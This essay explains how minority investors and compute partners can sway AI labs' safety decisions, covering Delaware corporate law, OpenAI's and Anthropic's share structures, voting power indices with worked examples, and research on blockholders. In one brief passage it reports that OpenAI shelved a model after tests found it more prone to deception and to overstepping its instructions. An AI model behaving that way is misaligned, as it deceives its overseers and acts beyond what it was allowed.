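# How much control minority investors and compute partners have over AI labs' safety decisions

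## Who can decide what at an AI lab

AI labs are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. This takes a great deal of money and many specialised chips, and labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic get most of both from other companies. Each of these companies is a minority investor, meaning it holds less than half of the lab's shares or profit rights. Some are also compute partners, which supply the lab with chips or cloud capacity. Their influence matters most for the lab's safety decisions. These are decisions to release, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, to change the lab's safety rules, or to appoint or remove the people who make such decisions.

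OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the business has been called OpenAI Group PBC. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of its directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held 47%. Microsoft therefore had no power to appoint a director, despite having a slightly larger stake than the Foundation.

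At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's co-founders include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Amazon and Google are among its investors and also supply it with computing power. In November 2026 the company closed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

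### Shareholders, directors and managers

Both are Delaware companies, and Delaware law splits authority between shareholders, directors and managers. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, as Anthropic noted in a 2023 account of its governance. Shareholders must also approve what the legal text *Functions And Powers Of Directors* calls fundamental corporate acts, such as amending the charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of share.

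Almost everything else falls to the board. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, puts the company's business under the board's management or direction unless the charter provides otherwise. The state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, lists long-term business plans and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. So even a shareholder with most of the votes cannot order a company to release a product, though it can replace the directors with people who will. A charter could in principle give an investor a say over particular decisions, but finding out whether one does requires reading the charter.

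Courts rarely interfere with a board's decisions. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors made with due care and in good faith, even if it later looks unwise, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it. An investor who believes that a delayed model cost it money is therefore unlikely to win in court.

Boards leave most daily decisions to managers, including how to organise safety work. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, such a reorganisation doesn't need a shareholder vote.

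### Profits without votes, and other investors' rights

A company's charter can separate a share's voting rights from its claim on profits. An investor who mainly wants a return may accept shares without votes, and founders who want to keep control have a reason to offer them. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus, describes classes of stock that differ in this way. Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", have the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company of the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A partner could therefore own many billions of dollars' worth of Class N stock and have no vote in an ordinary election of directors. If it sold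 those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they would generally convert to Class A shares, and the buyer would get the votes.

Investors in companies that have not yet gone public usually hold preferred stock. Its holders are paid before ordinary shareholders when the company distributes dividends or is sold, and they often have separate voting rights. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares later on agreed terms. Until then, its holder is a creditor and has no vote.

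A protective provision is an investor's contractual right to veto listed actions, such as a sale of the company or a new class of shares. But in 2023 Anthropic used the term for a weaker right, which would only give its trust notice of certain actions. A board observer attends directors' meetings without a vote. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is an observer on the board of OpenAI Group.

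OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director meets this duty if the balancing decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board is therefore free to delay a model at shareholders' expense, and nearly as free to release one.

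Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the balance. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. Any large investor can therefore easily meet the threshold, but the lenient standard makes the suit hard to win.

### How a finished model comes to be delayed

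In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to overstep its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

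The general path for such decisions is public. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for models that might cause severe harm, sets it out as follows:

1. Before release, the model goes through a set of automated tests. Staff compile the results in a report on its capabilities and, where the risk calls for it, write a second report on the planned safeguards.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal experts, reviews the reports. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones.
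3. The chief executive, or someone whom the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand information. The board can reverse it.

The advisory group is weaker than its place in the sequence suggests. The chief executive or the designate appoints its members and its chair, members serve for one year at a time, and management may decide without the group's participation. The board committee is stronger. Under an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general, it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

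Investors have no step in this sequence. The advisory group and various company officers, but not investors, may propose changes to OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to the same procedure for release decisions. Employees also seem to place responsibility within the company. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their protest in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

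It is harder to tell who at Anthropic has the final say over releasing a dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found no clear answer in the company's prospectus. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board. Without such a requirement, Delaware law by default lets the board make the decision itself or leave it to managers.

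### Six ways in for an investor

An investor that wanted to cause or reverse a delay would have to act outside this procedure, and it could do so in six ways.

A shareholder vote can affect the model only through the directors. Voting is slow and useful only if the investor, alone or with allies, has enough votes to change the board. No ordinary shareholder can do this at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints the directors.

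An investor's nominee on the board can see the evidence and argue when directors review a delay, but has only one vote among several. Before Anthropic listed its shares, holders of voting preferred stock elected one of its seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Directors also owe loyalty to the company and its stockholders as a whole, so a nominee may not lawfully put the investor's interests above the company's.

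A veto covers only the actions it lists. Protective provisions typically cover share issues and sales of the company, and would rarely cover model releases. But if delaying a release leaves the lab short of cash and it needs to issue a new class of shares, whoever can veto that issue can ask for something in return. The list of covered actions may be secret. According to loops, earlier versions of Anthropic's charter required approval for certain matters from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by preferred shareholders, and a confidential agreement named the matters. Since either approval was enough, the investors' director could not block a matter that 61% of the directors supported.

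A contract can make it expensive for a lab to delay a model's release, even if the contract never mentions safety. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. If a delay pushed revenue below a target, Anthropic could lose money it had planned to spend. Contracts can also restrain investors, and the same filings show a 12% cap on Amazon's stake.

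An investor can also refuse further money or compute. In October 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reportedly approved $22.5 billion for OpenAI on condition that the lab complete its restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025). The condition concerned the company's legal form rather than any particular model, but it shows a minority investor making funding depend on a governance decision. A chip or cloud supplier can apply similar pressure, which economists call hold-up, by declining to extend capacity. Its position is stronger if the lab cannot quickly move its work elsewhere.

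An investor needs no legal right to give advice, and any large investor can call the chief executive. The influence of that advice depends on the investor's expertise, the personal trust between them, and which other routes of influence the investor could use next.

### Formal control, real control and four claims about influence

Formal control is a legal right to decide or veto, held through votes, board appointments or contract. Real control is the ability to change what is decided, with or without such a right. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a theory of authority on a similar distinction. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no formal control over releases, but it would have considerable real control if chief executives nearly always followed its recommendations. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had formal control but much less real control. It used its right to dismiss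 the chief executive, Sam Altman, but four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

People who say that investors "control" a lab may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

People who say an investor controls a lab's safety decisions may mean that the investor can make those decisions even if the directors disagree. To do that, the investor would need to control a majority of the board or have a charter or contract clause that gives it the decision.

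People who say a minority investor has control may mean that it can block decisions. An investor with a veto can keep things as they are but cannot choose what happens instead. This matters a lot for model releases, because a veto could delay a release but could not force one. A veto over new safety rules or new directors would be more worrying, since keeping the current rules or board may be the unsafe option.

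A weaker claim is that the lab still chooses, but the investor can make a decision more expensive through lost funding, higher chip prices or a damaged partnership. Where the contracts are public, outsiders can roughly estimate these losses and compare them with the lab's revenue and cash. If the losses would threaten the company's survival, the investor's ability to impose them has nearly the same effect as the power to block the decision.

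Finally, decision-makers may act on what they expect an investor to want, even if the investor does nothing. A chief executive who expects a delay to hurt the next funding round may release a model without any investor asking for it. Anthropic made a general version of this point in 2023, when it wrote that all the key mechanisms of accountability in company law push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Anticipation is the hardest of the four to test, because it leaves no vote, letter or contract clause as evidence. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so if its managers feared displeasing investors, that fear did not outweigh the test results in that case. The cancellation doesn't show whether managers considered other delays and never proposed them.

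## How voting power is calculated

Voting is the only route to investor influence whose strength outsiders can calculate from published numbers. A shareholder with 27% of the votes seldom has 27% of the power, because a block's power depends on the majority that the rules require and on the size of the other blocks. A 27% holder is in a strong position among thousands of small shareholders, but if a single rival holds 51%, the same holder can't win a vote that the rival opposes.

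A voting power index measures how often a voter's choice would change the result. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published one of the two best-known indices in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954). The other is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who proposed it in 1965, although Lionel Penrose had reached the same idea in 1946. Shapley and Shubik mainly had legislatures in mind, where a voting rule can hide a bias that its designers never intended. They also saw that the method suited shareholder voting, as Crama and Leruth (2011) point out in *Power Indices and the Measurement of Control in Corporate Structures*.

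### Winning groups and pivotal voters

Both indices treat a decision as a weighted voting game. Each voter has a weight, which is its share of the votes, and the quota is the total weight a proposal needs to pass. For ordinary company decisions, the quota is just over half. Each voter casts all its votes the same way, for or against the proposal. A group of voters is winning if its combined weight reaches the quota, and losing otherwise.

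A voter is pivotal for a losing group if the group wins once that voter joins. Each such case is a swing. Write q for the quota, w(i) for the weight of voter i, and w(T) for the combined weight of a group T that does not include i. Then i has a swing with T when

q − w(i) ≤ w(T) < q

The group falls short of the quota without voter i's votes but reaches it with them. Both indices add up a voter's swings and differ only in how much each swing counts.

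### Two ways to count swings

For the Shapley-Shubik index, imagine that the voters line up in random order to support a proposal, with every order equally likely. At some point one voter's arrival brings the total up to the quota, and that voter gets the credit. The index is the fraction of all orders in which a given voter is the pivotal one. With n voters there are n! possible orders (n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1). If the group T has t members, they come first and i comes directly after them in t!(n − t − 1)! of those orders. So:

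Shapley-Shubik index of i = the sum, over all of i's swings, of t!(n − t − 1)! / n!

Each order has exactly one pivotal voter, so the voters' indices add up to 1. Shapley also proved that this is the only way to divide power that satisfies two conditions. Voters in equal positions must get equal power, and analysing two independent committees as one system must not change the division of power in either.

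The Banzhaf index ignores order. Suppose that every voter tosses a fair coin to choose between yes and no. The n − 1 voters other than i can then split in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways, and

Banzhaf measure of i = the number of i's swings / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Banzhaf measure for voter i is the probability that i's vote is decisive. The measures usually don't add up to 1, because several voters may be decisive at once, or none. Researchers therefore often divide each voter's swings (the combinations of other votes in which that voter is decisive) by the total for all voters. The result, the normalised Banzhaf index, gives each voter's share of the power but is no longer a probability.

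The formulas are based on different ideas of what a vote is for. Shapley's theory concerned bargaining, in which the members of a winning group divide a prize among themselves. The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that most votes decide whether an organisation will do something, and the winners cannot divide that result. He also saw no reason to give a swing more weight in a very small or very large group, as the Shapley-Shubik formula does. With ten voters, that formula gives a swing a weight of 1/10 if nobody else has joined the group, but 1/1,260 if four others have. A shareholder vote to replace directors who had delayed a model would fit Coleman's description well, which is a reason to prefer the Banzhaf index for this subject.

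### A company with four shareholders

Suppose shareholders A, B, C and D hold 45%, 30%, 15% and 10% of a company's votes, and the quota to pass a decision is 51%. A can win with any one of the others. Without A, the other three hold 55% and can win only if they all agree.

| Holder | Votes | Losing groups that win if this holder joins | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | B; C; D; B and C; B and D; C and D | 6 |
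| B | 30% | A; C and D | 2 |
| C | 15% | A; B and D | 2 |
| D | 10% | A; B and C | 2 |

There are 12 swings in all, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 6/12 = 1/2 for A and 2/12 = 1/6 for each of the others. A's vote is decisive in 6 of 8 cases, a probability of 3/4, and D's is decisive in 2 of 8, a probability of 1/4.

The Shapley-Shubik index gives the same shares. A is pivotal when it comes second or third in line, which happens in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share is 1/2. B, C and D are interchangeable and split the other 12 orders equally, so each has 4/24 = 1/6. The two indices agree here because every swing comes from a voter joining one or two others, and with four voters the Shapley-Shubik formula gives both group sizes equal weight.

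D therefore has as much power as B, with a third of B's votes. If D bought 20 percentage points from B, the two would swap stakes and neither's power would change. But if A bought 6 points from B, A would have 51% and could pass anything alone. Its power would rise from 1/2 to 1, and the other three would have none, despite holding 49% of the votes between them. The extra 0.1 in the 50.1% of votes attached to Anthropic's Class F share matters for the same reason, because it turns half the votes into a majority.

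### Vetoes and high quotas

If the stakes return to their original values and the quota rises to two-thirds, B, C and D can no longer pass anything without A, so A has a veto. A can win with B, or with C and D together. The normalised Banzhaf indices become 1/2, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10, while the Shapley-Shubik indices become 7/12, 1/4, 1/12 and 1/12. Kurz (2018) obtained the same two sets of figures for an example in *The power of the largest player* and compared them with two less common measures. The nucleolus gives the largest voter all the power, and the Public Good index gives it 40%. Even in this four-voter game, the largest voter's share of the power ranges from 40% to 100%, depending on the formula.

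In general, a voter can block a proposal alone if its weight is greater than 1 − q. With a quota of 91%, even D has a veto, and both indices give all four shareholders 1/4. These normalised figures don't show that the probability of casting a decisive vote has fallen from 3/4 to 1/8 for A and from 1/4 to 1/8 for D. It has fallen because most proposals now fail whatever any one voter does.

The United States has a veto of this kind at the International Monetary Fund. Dennis Leech, an economist at the University of Warwick, notes in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices* (2002) that it held about 18% of the votes and that important decisions need 85%. Leech disagrees with people who infer from this that it controls the Fund, because control would also require the power to get its own proposals adopted.

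### One large holder among countless small ones

Listed companies have thousands of shareholders, too many to list every possible voting group by hand. There is a shortcut when one shareholder has a large stake and the rest have tiny ones.

In a hypothetical company, one shareholder has 27% of the votes, 73 others have 1% each, and a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. If these 74 shareholders line up in random order, the large one is equally likely to be in any place. It is pivotal, meaning its votes take the total past half, if between 24 and 50 small shareholders are ahead of it. With 23 ahead, its votes would bring the total to exactly 50%, which is not enough, and with 51 ahead, the proposal would already have passed. The large shareholder is therefore pivotal in 27 of the 74 places, which gives it about 36.5% of the power.

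Now let the small holders become ever smaller and more numerous. In *Values of Large Games II* (1978), Milnor and Shapley call such a mass of voters an "ocean", to suggest that it has no order or cohesion. Let w be the large holder's stake, and let u be the fraction of the ocean that lines up ahead of it. Every value of u from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The small holders ahead have u(1 − w) of the votes, so the large holder is pivotal when

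u(1 − w) ≤ 1/2 and u(1 − w) + w > 1/2

This means that u lies between (1/2 − w)/(1 − w) and (1/2)/(1 − w). The distance between these limits, w/(1 − w), is therefore the holder's Shapley-Shubik index, also known as its Shapley value. A stake of 10% gives 11% of the power, 27% gives 37%, 40% gives 67%, and 49% gives 96%. The index reaches 1 at half the votes and stays at 1 for larger stakes. It rises steeply but smoothly in an ocean, whereas it jumps in a company with few holders.

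Raising the quota doesn't change this result until the large holder gains a veto. After that, the index is (1 − q)/(1 − w), which falls as the quota rises. With a quota of 85%, the 27% holder has a veto but an index of only 21%, because any group of shareholders in the ocean with about 15% of the votes can also block a proposal.

Under simple majority, a lone 30% holder has 43% of the power. If there is a second 30% holder, each has 25%, and the small shareholders have the other half with 40% of the votes. Shapley and Shubik noticed in 1954 that small holders have more power per share than large ones when two large holders have equal stakes. They thought this situation was highly unstable. Either large holder could gain a great deal of power by buying more shares or reaching an agreement with the other.

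The Banzhaf measure behaves quite differently when there are thousands of small holders. It treats each holder as voting at random, so the small holders' votes split almost evenly and a single large holder decides the result, however small its stake. Even with just 73 other holders of 1% each, the 27% holder is decisive more than 99% of the time. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) analyzes how the index behaves as the number of small voters grows and finds striking differences from the Shapley-Shubik index. A 27% stake, roughly what Microsoft has in OpenAI, can therefore represent 37% of the voting power under Shapley-Shubik or practically all of it under Banzhaf. Neither figure accounts for what the shares entitle their holder to vote on.

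Taken literally, the Banzhaf result is absurd for small stakes. Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, considers a company whose only known block is 5%. If the other shares are spread across an ocean of tiny holdings, the block's Banzhaf index is 1. If they are held in blocks of 1% each, it is 0.054. A 17% holder facing a 15% holder and an ocean also has an index of 1, though the 15% holder could overtake it by buying a modest number of shares.

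### What the indices show for real companies

A shareholder's voting power depends heavily on how the other shares are spread. In a sample of British companies, Leech (1988) found that power was more concentrated than ownership in every case. For the 2002 comparison of the two indices, Leech used 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder. The data included every holding above 0.25% in 1985 or 1986, and these holdings covered 66% of the shares in the median company. Leech calculated each index twice, treating the remaining shares first as blocks of 0.25% and then as an ocean of very small holdings.

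The table shows results for the largest shareholder in seven of the companies. The Shapley-Shubik figures are for small blocks, but the ocean version gives nearly identical results.

| Company | Largest stake | Second-largest stake | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf, small blocks | Banzhaf, ocean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berisford | 5.8% | 2.0% | 6% | 8% | 53% |
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 28% | 98% | 100% |
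| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 36% | 37% | 55% |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 45% | 93% | 97% |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Steel Brothers | 42.5% | 21.3% | 62% | 99% | 100% |

The largest shareholders in Sun Life and Liberty had stakes of almost the same size. Sun Life's second-largest shareholder had only a small stake, and the Banzhaf index gives the largest nearly all the voting power. Liberty's two largest shareholders had nearly equal stakes, and the index gives the larger one about a fifth of the power. The Shapley-Shubik index gives the largest shareholder similar power in both companies.

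In 85 companies in the sample, the largest shareholder held between 20% and 30%. The Shapley-Shubik index for these shareholders never exceeded 0.42, while the Banzhaf index ranged from 0.16 to 1. In 18 of the 19 companies where the largest shareholder held more than 40%, that shareholder's Banzhaf index was at least 0.95. The exception was the M and G Group, where one shareholder held 43% and another held 32%.

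To decide which index was better, Leech needed independent evidence of who really controlled a company. One source was Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, who studied large American corporations in 1932 through press reports, proxy fights (contests for shareholders' votes) and brokers' opinions. They concluded that about 20% of the votes was usually enough for working control, though the figure varied. Another source was the London Stock Exchange's rules, which set the threshold for control at 30%. On this evidence, a good index should be close to 1 for nearly all holders above 30% and for many between 20% and 30%. The Shapley-Shubik index failed that test, so Leech rejected it. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF, follows Leech in advising against the index when there are a few large voters and many small ones.

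Leech kept the Banzhaf index because it agreed with market opinion about 20% and 30% stakes, so its high values are not independent evidence that the opinion was right. The index also did not always meet the standard of 0.95. Among holders of 30% to 40%, it reached that level in only 11 to 14 of 30 companies. Leech attributed this to large rival holders, which is plausible for Bulgin.

In *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026), Zytnick found a similar pattern in US public companies by measuring how often the largest shareholder would be decisive across all possible groups of the other shareholders. Among largest shareholders with stakes of 25% to 30%, roughly two-thirds were decisive more than 80% of the time, and nearly a third were decisive more than 99% of the time. The typical holder in this range owned more than the next four holders combined. The size of the stake alone explained only about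 half of the variation in power between companies. Adding the concentration of the other large stakes raised this to 84%.

These numbers are relevant to a rule Delaware adopted after litigation over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla, in which Musk counted as a controlling shareholder with 22% of the votes. Under the new rule, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder because of their shares alone. Zytnick argues that this threshold excludes many shareholders who can dominate a vote. A 22% holder in a company with scattered ownership may be much more powerful than a 35% holder facing several large, united rivals.

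### Tests against board seats

Prigge tested voting power indices against shareholders' connections on company boards, a more direct measure of influence than market opinion. The sample was German listed companies from 1997 to 2000. Their shareholders elect members of a supervisory board, which appoints the management board. If an index measures real influence, shareholders who score highly on it should have more connections on both boards.

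For the largest shareholder, the plain percentage of votes predicted board connections at least as well as any index. For the second-largest, the indices did better because they account for the largest shareholder's strength, but simple adjustments to the percentages also worked. Most importantly, when Prigge looked only at companies without a majority shareholder, every measure failed to predict board connections, including the plain percentage.

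Neither the percentages nor the indices could show which large minority holders in Germany had board seats. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer influence over an AI lab from a minority stake. Some of the German holders may still have had influence without placing anyone on a board.

Other researchers have judged the measures by different criteria and reached different conclusions. According to Prigge's review, Edwards and Weichenrieder found that the Banzhaf index explained the market value of German companies less well than the Shapley-Shubik index or the plain percentage. Crama and colleagues found the Banzhaf index useful for explaining shareholders' returns in Britain, and Manjón-Antolín found little difference between the measures in Spain. All three studies rely on the doubtful assumption that powerful shareholders change a company's financial results in a known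 direction.

### Voters do not toss coins

The most common objection to the indices is that real voters don't vote at random. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi made this case with election data in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. Shareholders don't vote at random either. Brav, Cain and Zytnick (2021) found in *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* that individual American investors who vote tend to punish the managers of companies that perform badly. Professional investors have often voted the same way as each other. For years, companies could forecast results from the policies of a few large index funds and of proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how to vote, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026).

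Such patterns matter most for the Banzhaf index, which is high for a lone large holder because small votes cancel out. If funds with 20% between them follow the same policy, they amount to a second large holder, and a company that looked like Sun Life behaves like Liberty. Crozier and colleagues report that these blocs are now breaking up, which would make the remaining votes harder to predict and might strengthen the largest holder.

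Calculating voting power is also difficult because shareholders mostly want the same thing, a more valuable company. Leech responds that proposals which plainly raise a company's value won't lead to a contested vote. Votes are contested when the consequences are uncertain, as with rival merger plans or board candidates. A dispute over whether delaying a model protects or harms a lab's business could well lead to such a vote. However, a compute partner also earns money by selling chips or cloud capacity to the lab, so it may vote according to interests that the other shareholders don't have.

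The indices also cover only proposals that are already up for a vote, so they leave out the power to decide what comes to a vote. Under Delaware law, for instance, shareholders normally can't amend a charter until the directors have proposed the amendment. Voting records would not reveal the influence a shareholder has when managers anticipate its wishes, either. *Shareholder Voting Power and Ownership Control of Companies* (Leech, 2002) describes managers who know what a dominant shareholder wants so well that the two don't have to communicate.

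### Shareholders who do not vote

Many shares go unvoted, which tends to help a large holder who always votes. If a 27% holder votes but only 60% of the other shares do, the holder has 38% of the votes cast, and its Shapley value in an ocean of small holders rises from 37% to 62%. If fewer than 37% of the other shares voted, it would have a majority of the votes cast. Where a rule counts all existing shares, as Delaware generally does for charter amendments, an unvoted share has the same effect as a no vote, so low turnout helps whoever wants to block a change.

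Agarwal, Karakaş and colleagues (2026), in *De Facto Voting Power and the Value of Voting Rights*, found that a company's turnout changes little over time and that investors value votes more where turnout is low. But a published stake can overstate an investor's votes. According to *Institutional Ownership Overstates Voting Power* (2026), institutions that vote at all do so with an average of only 77% of the shares they report, because someone else, such as a client, often holds the right to vote. Leech accepts that assuming full turnout is unrealistic, but argues that the assumption makes large holders look weaker than they are, which strengthens a finding that they are powerful.

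Defenders of the indices generally say that they measure the voting rules and were never meant to forecast results. Crama and Leruth write that power indices neither explain nor predict how shareholders vote, and don't use voting records. On this view, treating votes as coin tosses is a neutral assumption for someone who doesn't yet know what the disputes will be about or who will take which side. This approach is reasonable for designing a voting system or asking what a block of shares could do in a future conflict. It provides weaker evidence about a particular past decision, because the preferences and alliances are often known.

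A voting power index should include only those who can vote on the decision being measured. For an ordinary election of directors, that excludes Microsoft at OpenAI and holders of Class N stock at Anthropic.

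## What research finds about large minority shareholders and suppliers

A shareholder who cannot win a vote can still argue, campaign or sell. Economists use "voice" for direct intervention through votes, private talks or public campaigns, and "exit" for selling or threatening to sell. Most research on voice and exit concerns blockholders, shareholders with a large stake, by convention 5% or more. In their survey *Blockholders*, Edmans and Holderness (2017) found no theoretical basis for the 5% line, which is simply the level at which most countries require disclosure.

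Large minority stakes are common. Edmans and Holderness describe 375 randomly chosen American listed companies, using data from about 1995. Of these, 96% had at least one blockholder, but only 12% had a majority shareholder. In companies with a blockholder, the largest held 26% on average. When the largest blockholder was an individual, that person or a named representative sat on the board in 91% of cases, compared with 5% for mutual funds.

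### Voice

An investor who pays for an intervention receives only part of the benefit, in proportion to its stake in the company. It gains by acting only if its share of the increase in the company's value exceeds the cost of intervening. If an intervention would cost $10 million and raise the company's value by $100 million, an investor with 5% of the shares would receive only $5 million and would not act, even though shareholders as a whole would be better off. An investor with 15% would receive $15 million and would act.

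If the change would raise the company's value by a percentage rather than a fixed sum, the dollar value of the stake matters more than the percentage held. In 2015 the investment firm Trian held 2.9% of the chemicals company DuPont, a stake worth $1.7 billion, and fought a board election to try to split the company. Trian lost, but DuPont still replaced its chief executive and later agreed to a merger and break-up much like the one Trian had wanted.

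Shareholders mostly press companies in private. Edmans and Holderness report that in a survey of institutional investors by McCahery, Sautner and Starks, talks with top managers were the most common form of intervention, ahead of votes against management. Carleton, Nelson and Weisbach studied private letters in which TIAA-CREF, a large American pension fund, asked companies to change their governance. The fund reached an agreement 95% of the time, and more than 70% of those agreements were reached without a shareholder vote. Counting only votes would have missed most of this influence. But a company can agree to a governance reform far more easily than it can change the release date of its main product.

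*Soft Shareholder Activism* (Levit, 2018) models private talks in which an investor cannot force its ideas on a company and must persuade the board or other shareholders. In the model, the threat of a public campaign makes these talks more productive. The option to sell shares helps only if the investor's proposal is riskier than leaving things alone, or if a campaign wouldn't work.

An investor may need few shares to change a company's board. In 2021, Engine No. 1, a new investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, proposed four directors, arguing that the oil company had invested its money badly and had no serious plan for a world that uses less oil. Three of the four won seats on the twelve-member board.

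The firm's own votes contributed practically nothing. Its candidates won because BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the largest managers of index funds, each backed at least some of them, and together the three held about a fifth of the shares. Several big public pension funds and proxy advisers also supported the campaign. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020 after years of weak returns, so the case appealed to investors who cared only about money. The campaign also depended on ordinary shareholders being able to elect Exxon's whole board. The same campaign would fail at OpenAI, however many investors joined it, because ordinary shareholders there elect no directors.

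The cost calculation above doesn't explain why Engine No. 1 ran its campaign. Its stake was worth about $40 million, so a 10% rise in Exxon's share price would have earned it $4 million, less than the campaign cost. But the firm gained a reputation, and a month later it launched a fund open to the public.

According to Edmans and Holderness, Becht, Franks, Grant and Wagner found that activist hedge funds achieved at least one of their aims in 61% of American cases. Brav, Jiang, Ma and Tian found that companies spent less on research after such a fund announced a stake, but they produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. At an AI lab, investors who wanted a narrower research programme might well start by cutting safety work that brings in no revenue.

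However, activists choose their targets, and Edmans and Holderness know of no credible natural experiment that would separate the effect of a large block of shares from the investor's reasons for buying it. Most comparisons between companies with and without blockholders therefore show little about whether blockholders caused the differences.

### Exit

Investors can sell their shares even if those shares carry no votes. *The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) and *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, 2009) separately model how the threat of selling can discipline managers. A large shareholder has good reason to study the company. If it finds that managers are doing harm, it sells, other traders infer bad news, and the price falls. Managers whose pay or jobs depend on the share price expect this and avoid behaviour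 that would cause a sale. When the threat works well, the shareholder rarely sells, so outsiders see no sign of its influence.

Edmans and Holderness give a simple version that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a decision would add 100 to a company's long-run value, but ordinary investors can't observe it. The chief executive puts 60% weight on the current share price and 40% on long-run value, and would bear a personal cost for making the decision. Without an informed shareholder, the share price doesn't react, so the executive counts a benefit of only 40 and acts only if the personal cost is below 40.

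The result changes if there is also a blockholder who always finds out what the executive did and sells when the executive did nothing. Other shareholders sell for unrelated reasons half the time, which partly hides the blockholder's trades, so on average the price reflects half of the difference in value, or 50. The executive counts an extra 60% of that, or 30, and will accept a personal cost of up to 70.

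Edmans's own model concerns investments that lower profits now and pay off later. Small shareholders see only the low profits. If an informed blockholder keeps its shares, other traders infer that the company is investing rather than failing, which supports the share price. Delaying an AI model's release is similar if the delay protects the lab's future business. The lab loses revenue immediately, and outsiders may never see the test results that led to the delay. A well-informed blockholder could therefore make it easier for managers to delay.

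The threat of exit can also discourage managers from taking actions that would benefit shareholders. Admati and Pfleiderer found that this threat has quite different effects depending on whether shareholders want the action. In one variant of their model, everyone can see that managers have acted, but only the blockholder knows how much value they created. If the amount is small, the blockholder sells, which hurts managers for doing something mildly useful. An announced delay with a modest commercial benefit fits this variant well.

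All of these models also define a good decision as one that raises the company's value. If a delay would protect the public at shareholders' expense, a more effective threat of exit makes the delay less likely.

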